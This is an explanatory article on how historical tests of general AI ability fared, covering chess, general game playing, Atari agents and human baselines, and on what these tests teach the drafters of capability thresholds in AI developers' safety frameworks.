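# How tests of general AI fared, and what they teach about writing capability thresholds

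## Benchmarks, milestones and capability thresholds

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) judge their systems mostly by setting them tasks and scoring the results. Some have proposed tests that, in their view, only a general system could pass, meaning one whose ability reaches well beyond the tasks in the test. AI companies now write similar criteria into their safety policies. They describe abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as coaching a novice through making a biological weapon, and promise particular safeguards once a model has them. California has required large developers to publish such policies since January 2026. People who draft these policies face choices that the designers of the older tests also faced, and enough time has passed to see how some of those choices turned out.

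### Benchmarks, pass marks and baselines

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks for language models are often lists of questions with known answers, ranging from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) credits much of the field's progress to this format, because every team faces the same test set, anyone can repeat the measurement, and repeating it takes few resources. He distinguishes benchmarks from contests against people or other machines, which are the usual way to measure strength at chess.

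A *generality test* is a benchmark or contest whose authors presented success as evidence of broad ability, beyond skill at its own tasks. A spelling contest for computer programs would be a generality test only if its organisers claimed that any program able to win it must understand English.

The *pass mark* is the score or condition that a benchmark's creators define in advance as success. Many benchmarks have none, and researchers just use them to rank systems. When a benchmark does have a pass mark, it often comes from a *human baseline*, which is the performance of particular people under particular conditions. The choice of people and conditions matters, since "human level" at chess could mean a club player with one minute per move or a grandmaster with an hour. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) left human baselines out of its method because they are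 often missing or inconsistent, and a comprehensive one is often impossible to obtain.

Their subject was *saturation*, the state in which leading systems score so near the top of a benchmark that it no longer tells them apart. They measured the crowding at the top of 60 language-model benchmarks with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ (standard error of that difference)

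For a benchmark with 10,000 questions, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root, 100, as the effective size, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. If the best model scores 90 per cent and the fifth-best 88, the standard error is about 4.4 points, R is 0.45 and the index is 0.82, which they label high saturation. If the fifth-best scores 80 instead, the index drops to 0.02.

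By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. Older benchmarks were saturated more often, and keeping the test questions private made little difference. But the labels depend heavily on how many questions the index counts. With all 10,000 questions counted, the two-point gap in the example would be more than four standard errors wide and the index would be practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues made that change on their own data, the ranking of the benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly moved (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18 per cent of them kept the same label. Any division of a continuous score into categories, including a pass mark, has this problem.

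Saturation is also different from reaching human level. Models can all exceed the human baseline and still differ measurably from one another. Their scores can also cluster far below it, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, and may spread out again when a new kind of model appears.

### The chess example

Western intellectuals long regarded chess as the highest form of mental activity, and the founders of computing and AI inherited that view, according to the Computer History Museum. Allen Newell, one of those founders, wrote in 1973 that chess involves planning, evaluation and several varieties of learning. On that view, a machine would need those abilities to master the game. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that played only chess would ever beat everyone, and that the programs that did would be "programs of general intelligence",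 liable to get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry (quoted in Ernest Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*).

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match by searching through possible moves. A chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each line and picks the move that leads to the best result against the best replies. With about 38 legal moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead means some two million sequences. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning drops a line as soon as the opponent has one good answer to it, which can cut the effective choices per turn to about six and the sequences to about 1,300. According to the Computer History Museum, Deep Blue's software was mostly what chess programs had used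 twenty years earlier, and it won mainly because custom processors made it faster.

Deep Blue's chess ability did not carry over to anything else. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, published the week of the match, McDermott (1997) pointed out that the machine could neither recognise a chess piece nor hold a conversation about the game it had just won. Hofstadter had revised his opinion before the decisive match. In February 1996, after an earlier version of Deep Blue won the first game of a match it went on to lose to Kasparov, The Spokesman-Review quoted him as saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

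John McCarthy, another founder of AI, blamed how researchers had pursued the goal. They liked to call chess the fruit fly of AI, a simple organism for studying general mechanisms. In *AI as Sport*, a review for the journal *Science*, McCarthy (1997) compared computer chess to geneticists spending decades breeding fruit flies for racing. Under tournament pressure, programmers had dropped techniques that harder problems demand, such as rejecting a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position, and compensated with computing power. Chollet later argued that people must use general abilities to learn to play chess well, so their skill is good evidence of those abilities. The same inference can fail for a machine, which may reach that skill by a shortcut.

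McDermott accepted that Deep Blue was too narrow to count as intelligent, but he rejected the most popular reason for calling it unintelligent, that it searched "blindly" without understanding. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will build it out of small steps that are not themselves intelligent, as the brain does with neurons. He concluded that Deep Blue was "a little bit" intelligent. His distinction is useful to test designers because they can check for narrowness from the outside, by adding other tasks, while people can object to the mechanism behind any success once someone explains how the machine did it.

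The team that built Deep Blue never claimed that it was intelligent. Years earlier, other people had claimed that a chess victory would prove a machine intelligent, and they had to withdraw that claim.

### Three fates of a test

A test is *met* when a system reaches its pass mark under its rules. A high score doesn't count if the system had more time, computing power or help than the rules allow. A test is *reinterpreted* when a system reaches the pass mark but people take the result to show less than the test's authors announced, or something different. The label applies whether or not those people were right, which is part of a long dispute over moved goalposts. A test is *abandoned* when people stop running or using it, whether or not any system ever passed.

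A single test can have all three fates, as chess did when it was treated as a sign of general thought. Deep Blue met the pass mark, researchers decided that its win showed a narrow skill, and the match, in Chollet's account, ended the quest for a champion program. McCarthy wanted to keep chess as a research problem by holding tournaments with severe limits on computation. Those tournaments would have been a different test, with a pass mark that Deep Blue had not reached.

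Deep Blue's engineers knew the task in advance and could build for it alone. Other tests embody notions of generality that make this harder or ask for more:

- A general player can take up a game its programmers have never seen, working only from the written rules.
- A general agent (a program that perceives and acts) can master many different games with a single design.
- A general learner, on Chollet's definition, picks up new tasks efficiently, so skill bought with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge earns no credit.
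- A general intelligence in the broadest sense matches people across the board, in conversation or in the range of work they do.

### Safety frameworks

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it watches for and what it will do when a model has them. The developer states a level of ability, called the *capability threshold*, and tests its models for that ability. Someone named in the policy then makes a *determination*, the formal decision on whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the developer must put the required safeguards in place or hold the model back until it can.

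Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, calls such promises if-then commitments and gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The threshold in his example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. If a model can do this, its developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, closely enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

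The ideal test would take capable people without relevant expertise, give half of them the model and the other half only search engines and textbooks, and count how many in each group succeed in making and releasing the weapon. The difference between the groups is the model's *uplift*, or how much it raises a person's ability beyond what they could do without it. Nobody can run that experiment, but evaluators can ask volunteers to carry out comparable laboratory work with a harmless organism. This is slow and expensive, and when Karnofsky wrote, evaluators mostly used much simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry.

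Those questions are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably a poor weapons adviser. This assumes that the testers made a serious effort to get the model's best performance, a process evaluators call *elicitation*. Because a good score doesn't show that a model would be a good adviser, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, with safeguards due when tests suggest that a model is near the threshold, before anyone has shown that it is past it.

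Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on 19 September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter protections than the one below. The lowest level requires no protections and covers models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as one trained only to play chess. The policy set only one plain numerical pass mark. A model that succeeded at 50 per cent of a listed set of tasks would count as showing early signs of the ability to replicate itself without human help, and would need the protections of the third level.

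Anthropic had taken advice from ARC Evals, now called METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities. A week later the group set out the general scheme in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It argued for tying restrictions to test results partly because people who expected dangerous models soon and people who thought the worry premature could then agree to the same policy, which would halt development only if the dangerous abilities appeared. METR said this depended on the tests being accurate enough, and warned that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

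In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind. Under the terms given in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable unless it reduces them, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, nine of which included capability thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the other eight signatories had published nothing, and that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development when its safety measures were inadequate.

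### How a threshold differs from a generality test

A capability threshold and a test of general AI both turn performance, which comes in degrees, into a yes or no. Both require choosing tasks that stand in for an ability nobody can measure directly, and deciding what level of performance counts as a yes.

When a developer determines that its model has crossed a capability threshold, it takes on duties that may cost money and delay a release, whereas Deep Blue's victory obliged nobody to do anything. In most frameworks, the developer itself makes that determination. A team that enters a generality test wants its system to pass, but a company that applies its own threshold has a commercial reason to find that its model has not quite reached it. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar argument by the governance scholar Schuett, that the high cost of pausing development gives companies strong incentives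 to comply only superficially.

Test designers offer a high score on a generality test as proof of ability, whereas safety evaluators mostly use a low score on an easy test as proof that the ability is absent. Once a safety test saturates, as when every new model passes the biology questions, evaluators can no longer use it to clear any model. They must then either run the slow and expensive experiments or treat the threshold as crossed.

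Reinterpreting a capability threshold is also riskier than reinterpreting a milestone. Researchers could change their minds about chess without putting anyone at risk, but if a company decides, after its model has reached a threshold, that the threshold never meant much, it may also drop the safeguards attached to it. The order of steps in established risk management is meant to prevent this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard process in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and judges the result against them only after it has analysed the risk.

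## Playing an unseen game from its written rules

Deep Blue's engineers knew the game in advance, so they could do most of the thinking about it themselves. Programmers in general game playing can't do this. Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, describe the goal as a system that learns on its own to play many kinds of game skilfully, given only a description of the rules. The program receives that description as the match begins, so its programmers can't supply a library of openings or a table of piece values. They don't even know whether the game will have pieces. Genesereth and Björnsson argued that success would therefore depend on the intelligence of the player "rather than intelligence of the programmer".

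The contest became a test of generality because some people expected the ability to play unseen games to carry over to other tasks. IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules* suggested that a program that could learn new games might also handle the rules of society, in areas such as corporate law.

### From Metagame to an annual contest

Thielscher's *General Game Playing in AI Research and Education* credits the French researcher Jacques Pitrat with the first program that could in principle learn any chess-like board game from its rules. Pitrat published on the subject in 1968, before the contest existed.

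Barney Pell, a doctoral student at Cambridge in the early 1990s, worked out how to test such programs. His system, Metagame, automatically generated the rules of new chess-like games, and he wrote a player, Metagamer, that could play them without further human help. Generating the rules by machine is an easy way to guarantee that a game is new, so nobody can prepare for it in advance. The drawback was that all of Metagame's games resembled chess.

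In 2005 Pell, Michael Genesereth and Nathaniel Love announced a contest with a much wider range of games. Genesereth's group at Stanford University ran it at the conference of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers. The winner would receive $10,000. The rules excluded human players and programs from Stanford.

Ten to fifteen programs entered in a typical year. The best eight from an open preliminary round advanced to a knockout, where each match usually had three different games. The organisers wrote or chose the games, which ranged from simple puzzles to something like chess. Many were variants of familiar ones, such as draughts on a cylindrical board or nine boards of noughts and crosses played in parallel.

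### Rules written as logic

Entrants needed a common format for the rules, and the Stanford group created the Game Description Language (GDL) for this purpose. A description in GDL is a list of logical statements. Here is part of one for noughts and crosses:

```
role(cross)
role(nought)

init(cell(1,1,blank))
init(turn(cross))

legal(P, mark(R,C))   <=  true(turn(P)) & true(cell(R,C,blank))
legal(nought, wait)   <=  true(turn(cross))

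next(cell(R,C,x))     <=  does(cross, mark(R,C))
next(cell(R,C,x))     <=  true(cell(R,C,x))
next(turn(nought))    <=  true(turn(cross))

goal(cross, 100)      <=  line(x)
terminal              <=  line(x)
```

The arrow means "if", and capital letters stand for values that the program fills in. The *role* lines name the players. The *init* lines give the starting position, one for each square (the other eight are omitted here). Under the first *legal* rule, player P may mark the square in row R and column C if it is P's turn and the square is blank. All players move at once in GDL, so a game with turns needs a dummy move for whoever is waiting.

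The *next* rules produce the new position from the old one and the moves just made. A fact carries over only if some rule recreates it, so without the second *next* rule, every cross would disappear one turn after a player drew it. The *goal* rules award each player between 0 and 100 points, and *terminal* marks the end of the game. A full description would also define a line and add the matching rules for noughts and draws.

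The original Game Description Language (GDL) can describe any finite game without chance or hidden information (Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues, *Regular Games*, 2026). An extension in 2010 added support for dice and concealed cards. Noughts and crosses takes fewer than 50 lines of GDL, and chess, which has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, takes several hundred. Organisers commonly replaced every word except GDL's keywords with nonsense, so that programmers could not build in special treatment for a word like "bishop".

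A program called the game manager runs each match. It sends every player its role, the rules and two time limits. The start clock limits how long players may study the game before play begins, and the play clock limits the time for each move. At every step the manager collects the moves, works out the new position and sends each player the others' moves. Under the 2005 rules, it picked an arbitrary legal move for any player that ran out of time.

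Players typically had about ten minutes to study a game and tens of seconds for each move, and the contest rarely repeated a game. Thielscher thought this format held back learning methods, which need more time and benefit from playing the same game again.

### How the winners played

A program that can interpret the rules still has to choose good moves. It can rarely search to the end of a game, so it needs some way to judge unfinished positions. Chess programmers write an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by material and other features, but a general player has to build its own.

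Cluneplayer, by Jim Clune, won in 2005 with a handful of measures that apply to many games, including how many legal moves a player has, how few the opponent has, and how closely a position resembles a winning one. The program played practice games during the start clock to set each measure's weight for the game at hand.

The method failed badly in the 2006 final. The game was draughts on a cylinder, and Cluneplayer gave heavy weight to restricting its opponent's choices. Captures are compulsory in draughts, and the surest way to leave the opponent with a single legal move is to offer it a piece, so Cluneplayer gave away piece after piece. Fluxplayer, by Stephan Schiffel and Michael Thielscher, won the title. It also constructed its evaluation function from the rules.

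CadiaPlayer, by Hilmar Finnsson and Yngvi Björnsson of Reykjavik University, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012 by using Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a move by playing the game out many times, partly at random, and averaging the final scores. The program therefore seldom had to judge an unfinished position directly. *Recent Advances in General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Park and colleagues, 2015) divides the method into four steps. The program follows promising moves through the part of the game tree it has already stored, adds one new position, plays on at random until the game ends, and updates the averages of all the stored positions it passed through. It repeats these steps until time runs out.

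In the first of these steps, the program has to divide its effort between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. The usual formula, introduced to computer game playing in 2006 by Kocsis and Szepesvári, is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). In position s, the program tries the move a with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + C × √( ln N(s) ÷ N(s,a) )

Q(s,a) is the average score after move a so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and N(s,a) is the number of times the program has tried the move there. C is a constant that sets how strongly the program favours exploration. Suppose that a program playing noughts and crosses has visited the opening position 100 times, and that C is 40:

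| Opening move | Times tried | Average score | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 70 | 60 | 10.3 | 70.3 |
| Corner | 25 | 50 | 17.2 | 67.2 |
| Edge | 5 | 40 | 38.4 | 78.4 |

The program tries the edge next, although it has the worst average, because it has been tried in only five games. If the next game ends in a loss (0 points), the edge's average drops to 33.3 and its total to 68.4, and the following simulation goes to the centre. With C set to 10, the centre would have had the highest total from the beginning, and the program might have taken much longer to detect whether the edge was better than its average so far.

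The formula doesn't refer to any particular game, and the program only needs to simulate play and read off the result, so the method suits games that nobody has prepared for. Genesereth and Björnsson called its effect dramatic, and by 2013 almost every general player used some version of it. The 2015 survey by Świechowski and colleagues describes one of its weaknesses, "optimistic moves", which win unless the opponent finds the one good reply. Random opponents usually miss that reply, so the move looks excellent until the program has run a great many simulations.

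The founders had hoped programs would come closer to understanding the games they played. One of their examples, hodgepodge, consists of two unrelated games played side by side. If each has ten legal moves at every turn, a program that treats them as one game must consider a million sequences over three turns, while one that notices the split must consider only two sets of a thousand. Researchers had published algorithms for finding such structure, but as of 2013 nobody had used them effectively in the contest. The winning programs mostly used the rules to run simulations.

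### People, pass marks and the end of the contest

In later years the organisers added a demonstration match between the winning program and a person. The person won the first match, and the programs won all the later ones that Genesereth and Björnsson record. In 2012 CadiaPlayer beat Chris Welty, who helped develop IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson.

This is a very weak human baseline. One volunteer played a game that was new to him, under conditions that suit a computer. Nobody had defined a typical or expert human score, and the title did not depend on the match.

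The contest had no human-level pass mark. The champion was whichever program beat the others, so there was a champion every year, however well or badly the programs played. That is enough to encourage progress, and later winners could easily beat earlier ones. But no result marked the point at which a machine had become a general game player. A safety framework could not work this way, because a ranking of models does not show whether any of them has a dangerous ability.

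The international contest last took place in 2016, when Éric Piette's program WoodStock won. The organisers then suspended it. They think it had already served its main purpose of stimulating research. Miernik and colleagues attribute the field's decline to technical problems. Working out moves by logical deduction was slow, and complicated games needed such long descriptions that programs could barely play them. Several groups, including one with Piette, then designed faster languages. Meanwhile, DeepMind's AlphaZero and MuZero, which learn a game through long training, became the best-known general approach to board games.

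So this test was abandoned without ever being met, since it had no mark to meet.

### Video games with a simulator and no rules

The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, applied the idea to simple arcade games in the style of *Pac-Man* and *Space Invaders*. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2016) describes how the contest withheld the rules. A program received the position of each object on the screen and a number for its type, but was not told what the objects did or how to win. It had 40 milliseconds to choose each action.

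Entrants got a simulator instead of the rules. A program could simulate a possible result of moving left, then simulate further moves from there, and so look ahead as a chess program does. For a tree search, a simulator is nearly as good as the rules, because CadiaPlayer also used its rules mainly to simulate. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* points out that such planners depend heavily on a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games, and certainly the real world, cannot provide.

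The organisers were more careful about secrecy than most. Entrants could practise on public games and submit their programs as often as they liked to a server that ran them on ten hidden games and published a ranking. Another ten hidden games determined the final result. This second hidden set matters because entrants who can submit repeatedly may tune a program to games they have never seen by watching how its score changes.

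Fourteen programs entered the competition in 2014 and more than 70 in 2015. The winners won only about half of their games on average. No single method dominated, and programs did better when they first identified the type of game and then chose an algorithm to suit it. Perez-Liebana and colleagues concluded that the problem was far from solved. Here too, the competition ranked programs against each other and set no human-level threshold.

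All of this concerned the planning track, the only one running in the first two years. The organisers were preparing a learning track with no simulator, in which a program would play each game many times before the evaluation. That is closer to how agents learned Atari games from the screen and the score. The learning track would require a program to find out how the game works, which is a different ability from the quick use of a ready-made model that the planning track rewarded.

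### Language models as readers of rules

Unlike GDL players, language models can read an ordinary rulebook, and researchers have returned to games described by written rules to test how well the models follow what they read.

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the GDL rules of 35 games. They asked the models for the position after a given move, the list of legal moves, and the position after several moves, but did not ask them to win. They checked the answers against a conventional GDL interpreter, which is always right.

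The best of the four, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got the next position exactly right in 95.6 per cent of cases and the list of legal moves in 83.9 per cent. In chess it produced a perfect list only 15 per cent of the time, though most of the moves on its lists were correct. After five moves, its final position was right in 73.4 per cent of cases. Errors build up with each move, so a program that is right 95.6 per cent of the time at each step, with independent errors, would finish five steps correctly about 80 per cent of the time. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

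The team also disguised the words, as the old contest had done. Gemini's score after five moves fell from 73.4 to 64.3 per cent when random strings replaced the names, and to 52.3 per cent when the replacements were ordinary but irrelevant nouns, such as "chair" for a piece. Familiar words evidently help the model somewhat and misleading ones hurt it somewhat, but it kept most of its score in both cases. This is fairly good evidence that it was working from the rules and did not depend on the games having appeared in its training data.

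Some of the mistakes look like misapplied common sense. In one trading game, the author had left out the rules that let players keep their existing goods when they buy or grow something of a different kind, so under the rules as written those goods vanish. The models let players keep them, as if the missing rules were there. In some versions of draughts, the written rules drop the unused white squares from the position after the first move, but the models often kept them. A person might do the same, and it wouldn't matter in a casual game, but both are errors in a test of whether a system follows the rules as written.

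A more reliable approach is to have the model write a simulator and let a search program play the game. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that does this. A language model reads the rules in plain English, along with records of sample play, and turns them into a Python program. A conventional search program then uses the Python program to list the legal moves and look ahead. The search program avoids illegal moves only if the model translated the rules correctly. The design is close to that of a 2007 contest winner, except that a person no longer has to write the rules in logic.

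*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to search for the playing algorithms themselves. Its test set has 360 games built from the rules in Wikipedia articles, including Achi, a board game from Ghana. The set excludes duplicates that differ only in name. But a language model has probably read those articles in training. In 2005 a game was new if the programmers had not seen it, but a test for language models must also account for what was in the training data, so Pell's approach of generating fresh rules looks more useful now than it did then.

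Playing well straight from the rules is harder. According to NYU Tandon, language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games, and their successes at well-known ones often rely on an elaborate *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can use. If people build that software for one particular game, they are again doing part of the work that the test meant to leave to the machine. An article in Scientific American proposes a "Gardner test", which would give an AI a game's rules without warning and check whether it can follow them unaided. The Stanford contest set its entrants the same task, apart from the emphasis on surprise.

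### A program that plays any game and does nothing else

A small program with only a GDL interpreter and a UCT search could play any game described in GDL, but it could do nothing else. It does exactly what the definition requires, so whether to call it general is a useful test of the idea of generality.

The case for saying yes is better than it may seem, because the program can play an unlimited number of games, so nobody could have built in the answers. Genesereth and Björnsson add that many practical problems can be written as games, and the organisers more than once considered renaming the contest "General Problem Solving". The program is simple, but that is no objection if McDermott was right that any intelligence must consist of small steps that are not intelligent in themselves.

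The work that somebody must do before the program can start counts against it. To use it for planning deliveries, a person has to decide what a position is, which actions are possible and how good each outcome is, and then write all of this down without gaps. In many practical problems that is the hardest part. The founders had complained that Deep Blue's programmers did the interesting analysis in advance, and the same is true here of whoever writes the rules.

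The program is clearly narrow by McDermott's test, which is to add other tasks. It fails if the rules arrive in English or if it must infer them from watching other people play, and more computing power would not help with either. Genesereth and Björnsson themselves listed harder versions of the contest for the future, ending with "really general game playing", in which the player gets only sensors, some means of acting and a meter showing how well it is doing. The program also gets no better with practice, so it barely counts as intelligent under Chollet's definition, which concerns how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

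Range alone is also easy to achieve, since a program that picks legal moves at random can play every game in GDL. CadiaPlayer's achievement was to play many of them well, but the contest never defined "well". The small search program is general only across finite games that somebody has fully described. A language model that writes its own simulator from an English rulebook arguably has a wider range, but only where it gets the rules right.

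## One agent for many games

A general game player can't start until somebody has written out the rules. Other researchers gave a program only the screen, the controls and the score, so it had to learn each game by playing it. They hoped to find one design that could do this for many games. OpenAI (2016), then a six-month-old research laboratory, made it a technical goal to "solve a wide variety of games using a single agent".

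Researchers have used phrases like "single agent" and "general agent" for three different things:

- A learning algorithm works on many games, but each game needs a new network trained from scratch.
- One trained network plays many games, all of which it has practised.
- One trained network plays games it has never practised.

The difference matters when a new game comes out. Someone with only the algorithm must train another network, which can take the equivalent of years of play. A network that can handle unfamiliar games can start playing at once, as a person would. When OpenAI released Universe, a collection of games and other software for training agents, it complained that "our agents don't carry their experience along with them to new tasks", as quoted in bit-tech's *OpenAI launches Universe training platform*.

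### The Arcade Learning Environment

The Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, has more than 500 original games and is simple enough for a modern computer to run at a hundred times normal speed. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) turned these games into a test of what they called general competency. At each step, a program receives the 160-by-210-pixel picture and picks one of the 18 actions possible with a joystick and one button. Its reward is the change in the score.

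They gave three reasons for choosing Atari. The games vary a lot, they are interesting enough to resemble problems that matter, and independent companies made them, so no experimenter could design the tasks to suit a favourite method. To guard against tuning, the team adjusted its programs on five games and then ran them on 50 others, drawn at random. One method, which looked for objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five games and much worse on the 50. However, the 50 games were new only to the programmers, since the program played each one 5,000 times before the evaluation.

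The test had no pass mark. For comparison, the team reported the average of five attempts by a beginner who had never played an Atari game, but warned that this was not an accurate human benchmark. No program did well in every game, and in a few, such as *Tennis*, the best policy was to do nothing and so avoid losing points. Programs that could use the console software as a simulator, as General Video Game AI later allowed, did far better. One of these, UCT search, scored 290,700 points at *Asterix*, compared with 987 for the best learning program.

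### DQN and the human-normalised score

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2015, was the first program to play a large share of the games about as well as a person. It is a neural network that looks at the last few screens and predicts, for each possible action, how many points the player will go on to collect. After every action, the training program compares that prediction with a better-informed one:

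target = reward + γ × (highest prediction for the next screen)

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so points earned later count for less. Suppose the network predicts 10 points for firing, the shot earns 1 point, and its highest prediction for the next screen is 12. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88, so the training program adjusts the network to predict a little more than 10 for firing on similar screens. DQN repeated this over 200 million frames of each game, which Machado, Bellemare and colleagues calculated to be about 38 days of continuous play in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017).

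DQN used the same settings for every game, and it counted every reward as +1, 0 or −1 so that high-scoring games needed no special treatment. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network that played *Pong* could not play *Breakout*. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that DQN struggled with games that need long plans and give no points for long stretches, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. A year after the *Nature* paper, Google DeepMind (2016) reported that DQN's successors had reached human level in almost all the Atari games.

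Researchers usually measure human level on this scale:

normalised score = (agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

A program that presses buttons at random gets 0 per cent, and the human baseline is 100 per cent. The table applies the formula to the 2012 beginner and to BASS, one of the learning programs that Bellemare and colleagues tested:

| Game | Random | Beginner | BASS | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
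| *H.E.R.O.* | 712 | 6,087 | 6,459 | 107% |
| *Asterix* | 288 | 620 | 860 | 172% |
| *Zaxxon* | 0 | 820 | 2,069 | 252% |
| *Seaquest* | 108 | 156 | 665 | 1,160% |
| *Boxing* | −1 | −2 | 16 | −1,700% |

BASS beat the beginner at all five games. Its score at *Seaquest* is huge mostly because the beginner scored only 48 points more than random play. At *Boxing* the beginner did worse than random, so the denominator is negative and BASS's clear win turns into −1,700 per cent. Without *Boxing*, the program's results can be correctly summarised as 423 per cent (the mean), 212 per cent (the median) or 107 per cent (the worst game).

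### MuZero, Agent57 and the worst game

DeepMind also built single algorithms for several board games. AlphaZero, from 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It looked ahead with a tree search much like CadiaPlayer's, but evaluated positions with a neural network instead of random play. The network also suggested moves, and was trained on the results of the search. AlphaZero needed the rules of each game for its search. MuZero, from 2019, learned a model of how each game responds to moves, so it could play Atari games as well as the three board games. Both algorithms still used a separate network for each game.

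MuZero had the best average Atari score of its time, but it didn't learn some of the games at all. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first program to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set. During training, Agent57 earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, which keeps it exploring in games where hundreds of actions may pass before the first point. The network learns 32 ways of playing, which differ in how much they explore and how much weight they give to distant rewards. A controller chooses among them based on which has been scoring best in the current game.

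| | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean normalised score | 5,662% | 4,766% |
| Median | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| 5th percentile | 0.03% | 117% |
| Games above the human baseline | 51 | 57 |
| Mean with each game capped at 100% | 89.9% | 100% |

MuZero has the higher mean and median, but Agent57 does better on every measure that depends on the weakest games. MuZero scored 27,469 per cent at *Beam Rider*, which alone adds 482 points to its mean, and did no better than random play at *Venture*. At *Skiing*, random play scores −17,098, the human baseline is −4,337 and a perfect run scores −3,272, so even a perfect player gets only 108 per cent. A team can therefore raise its mean far more by working on *Beam Rider* than on *Skiing*, and using the mean to judge agents can steer research accordingly.

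For a claim of general ability, then, an agent's worst game is more informative than its average. Tests for dangerous abilities should instead look at a model's best result, because a model that can help build one kind of weapon is dangerous however badly it does on the others. An average could hide that ability, just as it hid the result on *Venture*.

Agent57 passed the baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames each. *Skiing* took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play at normal speed.

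### How researchers reinterpreted the Atari result

Much of the criticism of Atari scores came before Agent57 passed the baseline, and some of it concerned memorisation. The games contain almost no randomness, so the same button presses produce the same result, and a program can memorise a good sequence without using the screen image. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called the Brute, which repeats the best sequence it has found and occasionally tries a random change. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 games.

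Their remedy was *sticky actions*. At every step there is a 25 per cent chance that the console repeats the previous action instead of the new one. This cut the Brute's score at *Asterix* from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123, which is good evidence that DQN had learned to respond to the screen. Machado and colleagues also found that many teams no longer kept separate games for tuning and testing. Some chose their settings using the whole collection, and some tuned them for each game. Both practices undermine any claim about games the designers had not prepared for.

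The human baseline was weak as well. For *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde looked up the world records for 58 games. The median record was 4,400 per cent on the usual scale, compared with a median of about 200 per cent for Rainbow, a leading successor to DQN. Measured against the records, Rainbow's median was 4.2 per cent. Under the stricter test rules that Machado and colleagues had recommended, its median was 2.6 per cent and it beat the record in only one game.

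Time limits explain part of the gap. Researchers commonly stopped each game after 30 minutes, and some stopped after five, whereas record holders had played for hours. In easy games such as *Atlantis*, where a good program never dies, the score depends mostly on the time allowed. But when Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit, Rainbow's median rose only to 2.8 per cent, so the limit was not the main reason it fell short.

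Badia and colleagues accepted that the baseline might underestimate what people can do, but defended it as a mark of "reasonable performance". That is a sensible pass mark, and Agent57 reached it. Reaching it doesn't justify the word "superhuman", though. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) reserves that word for a program that surpasses people in both final score and speed of learning.

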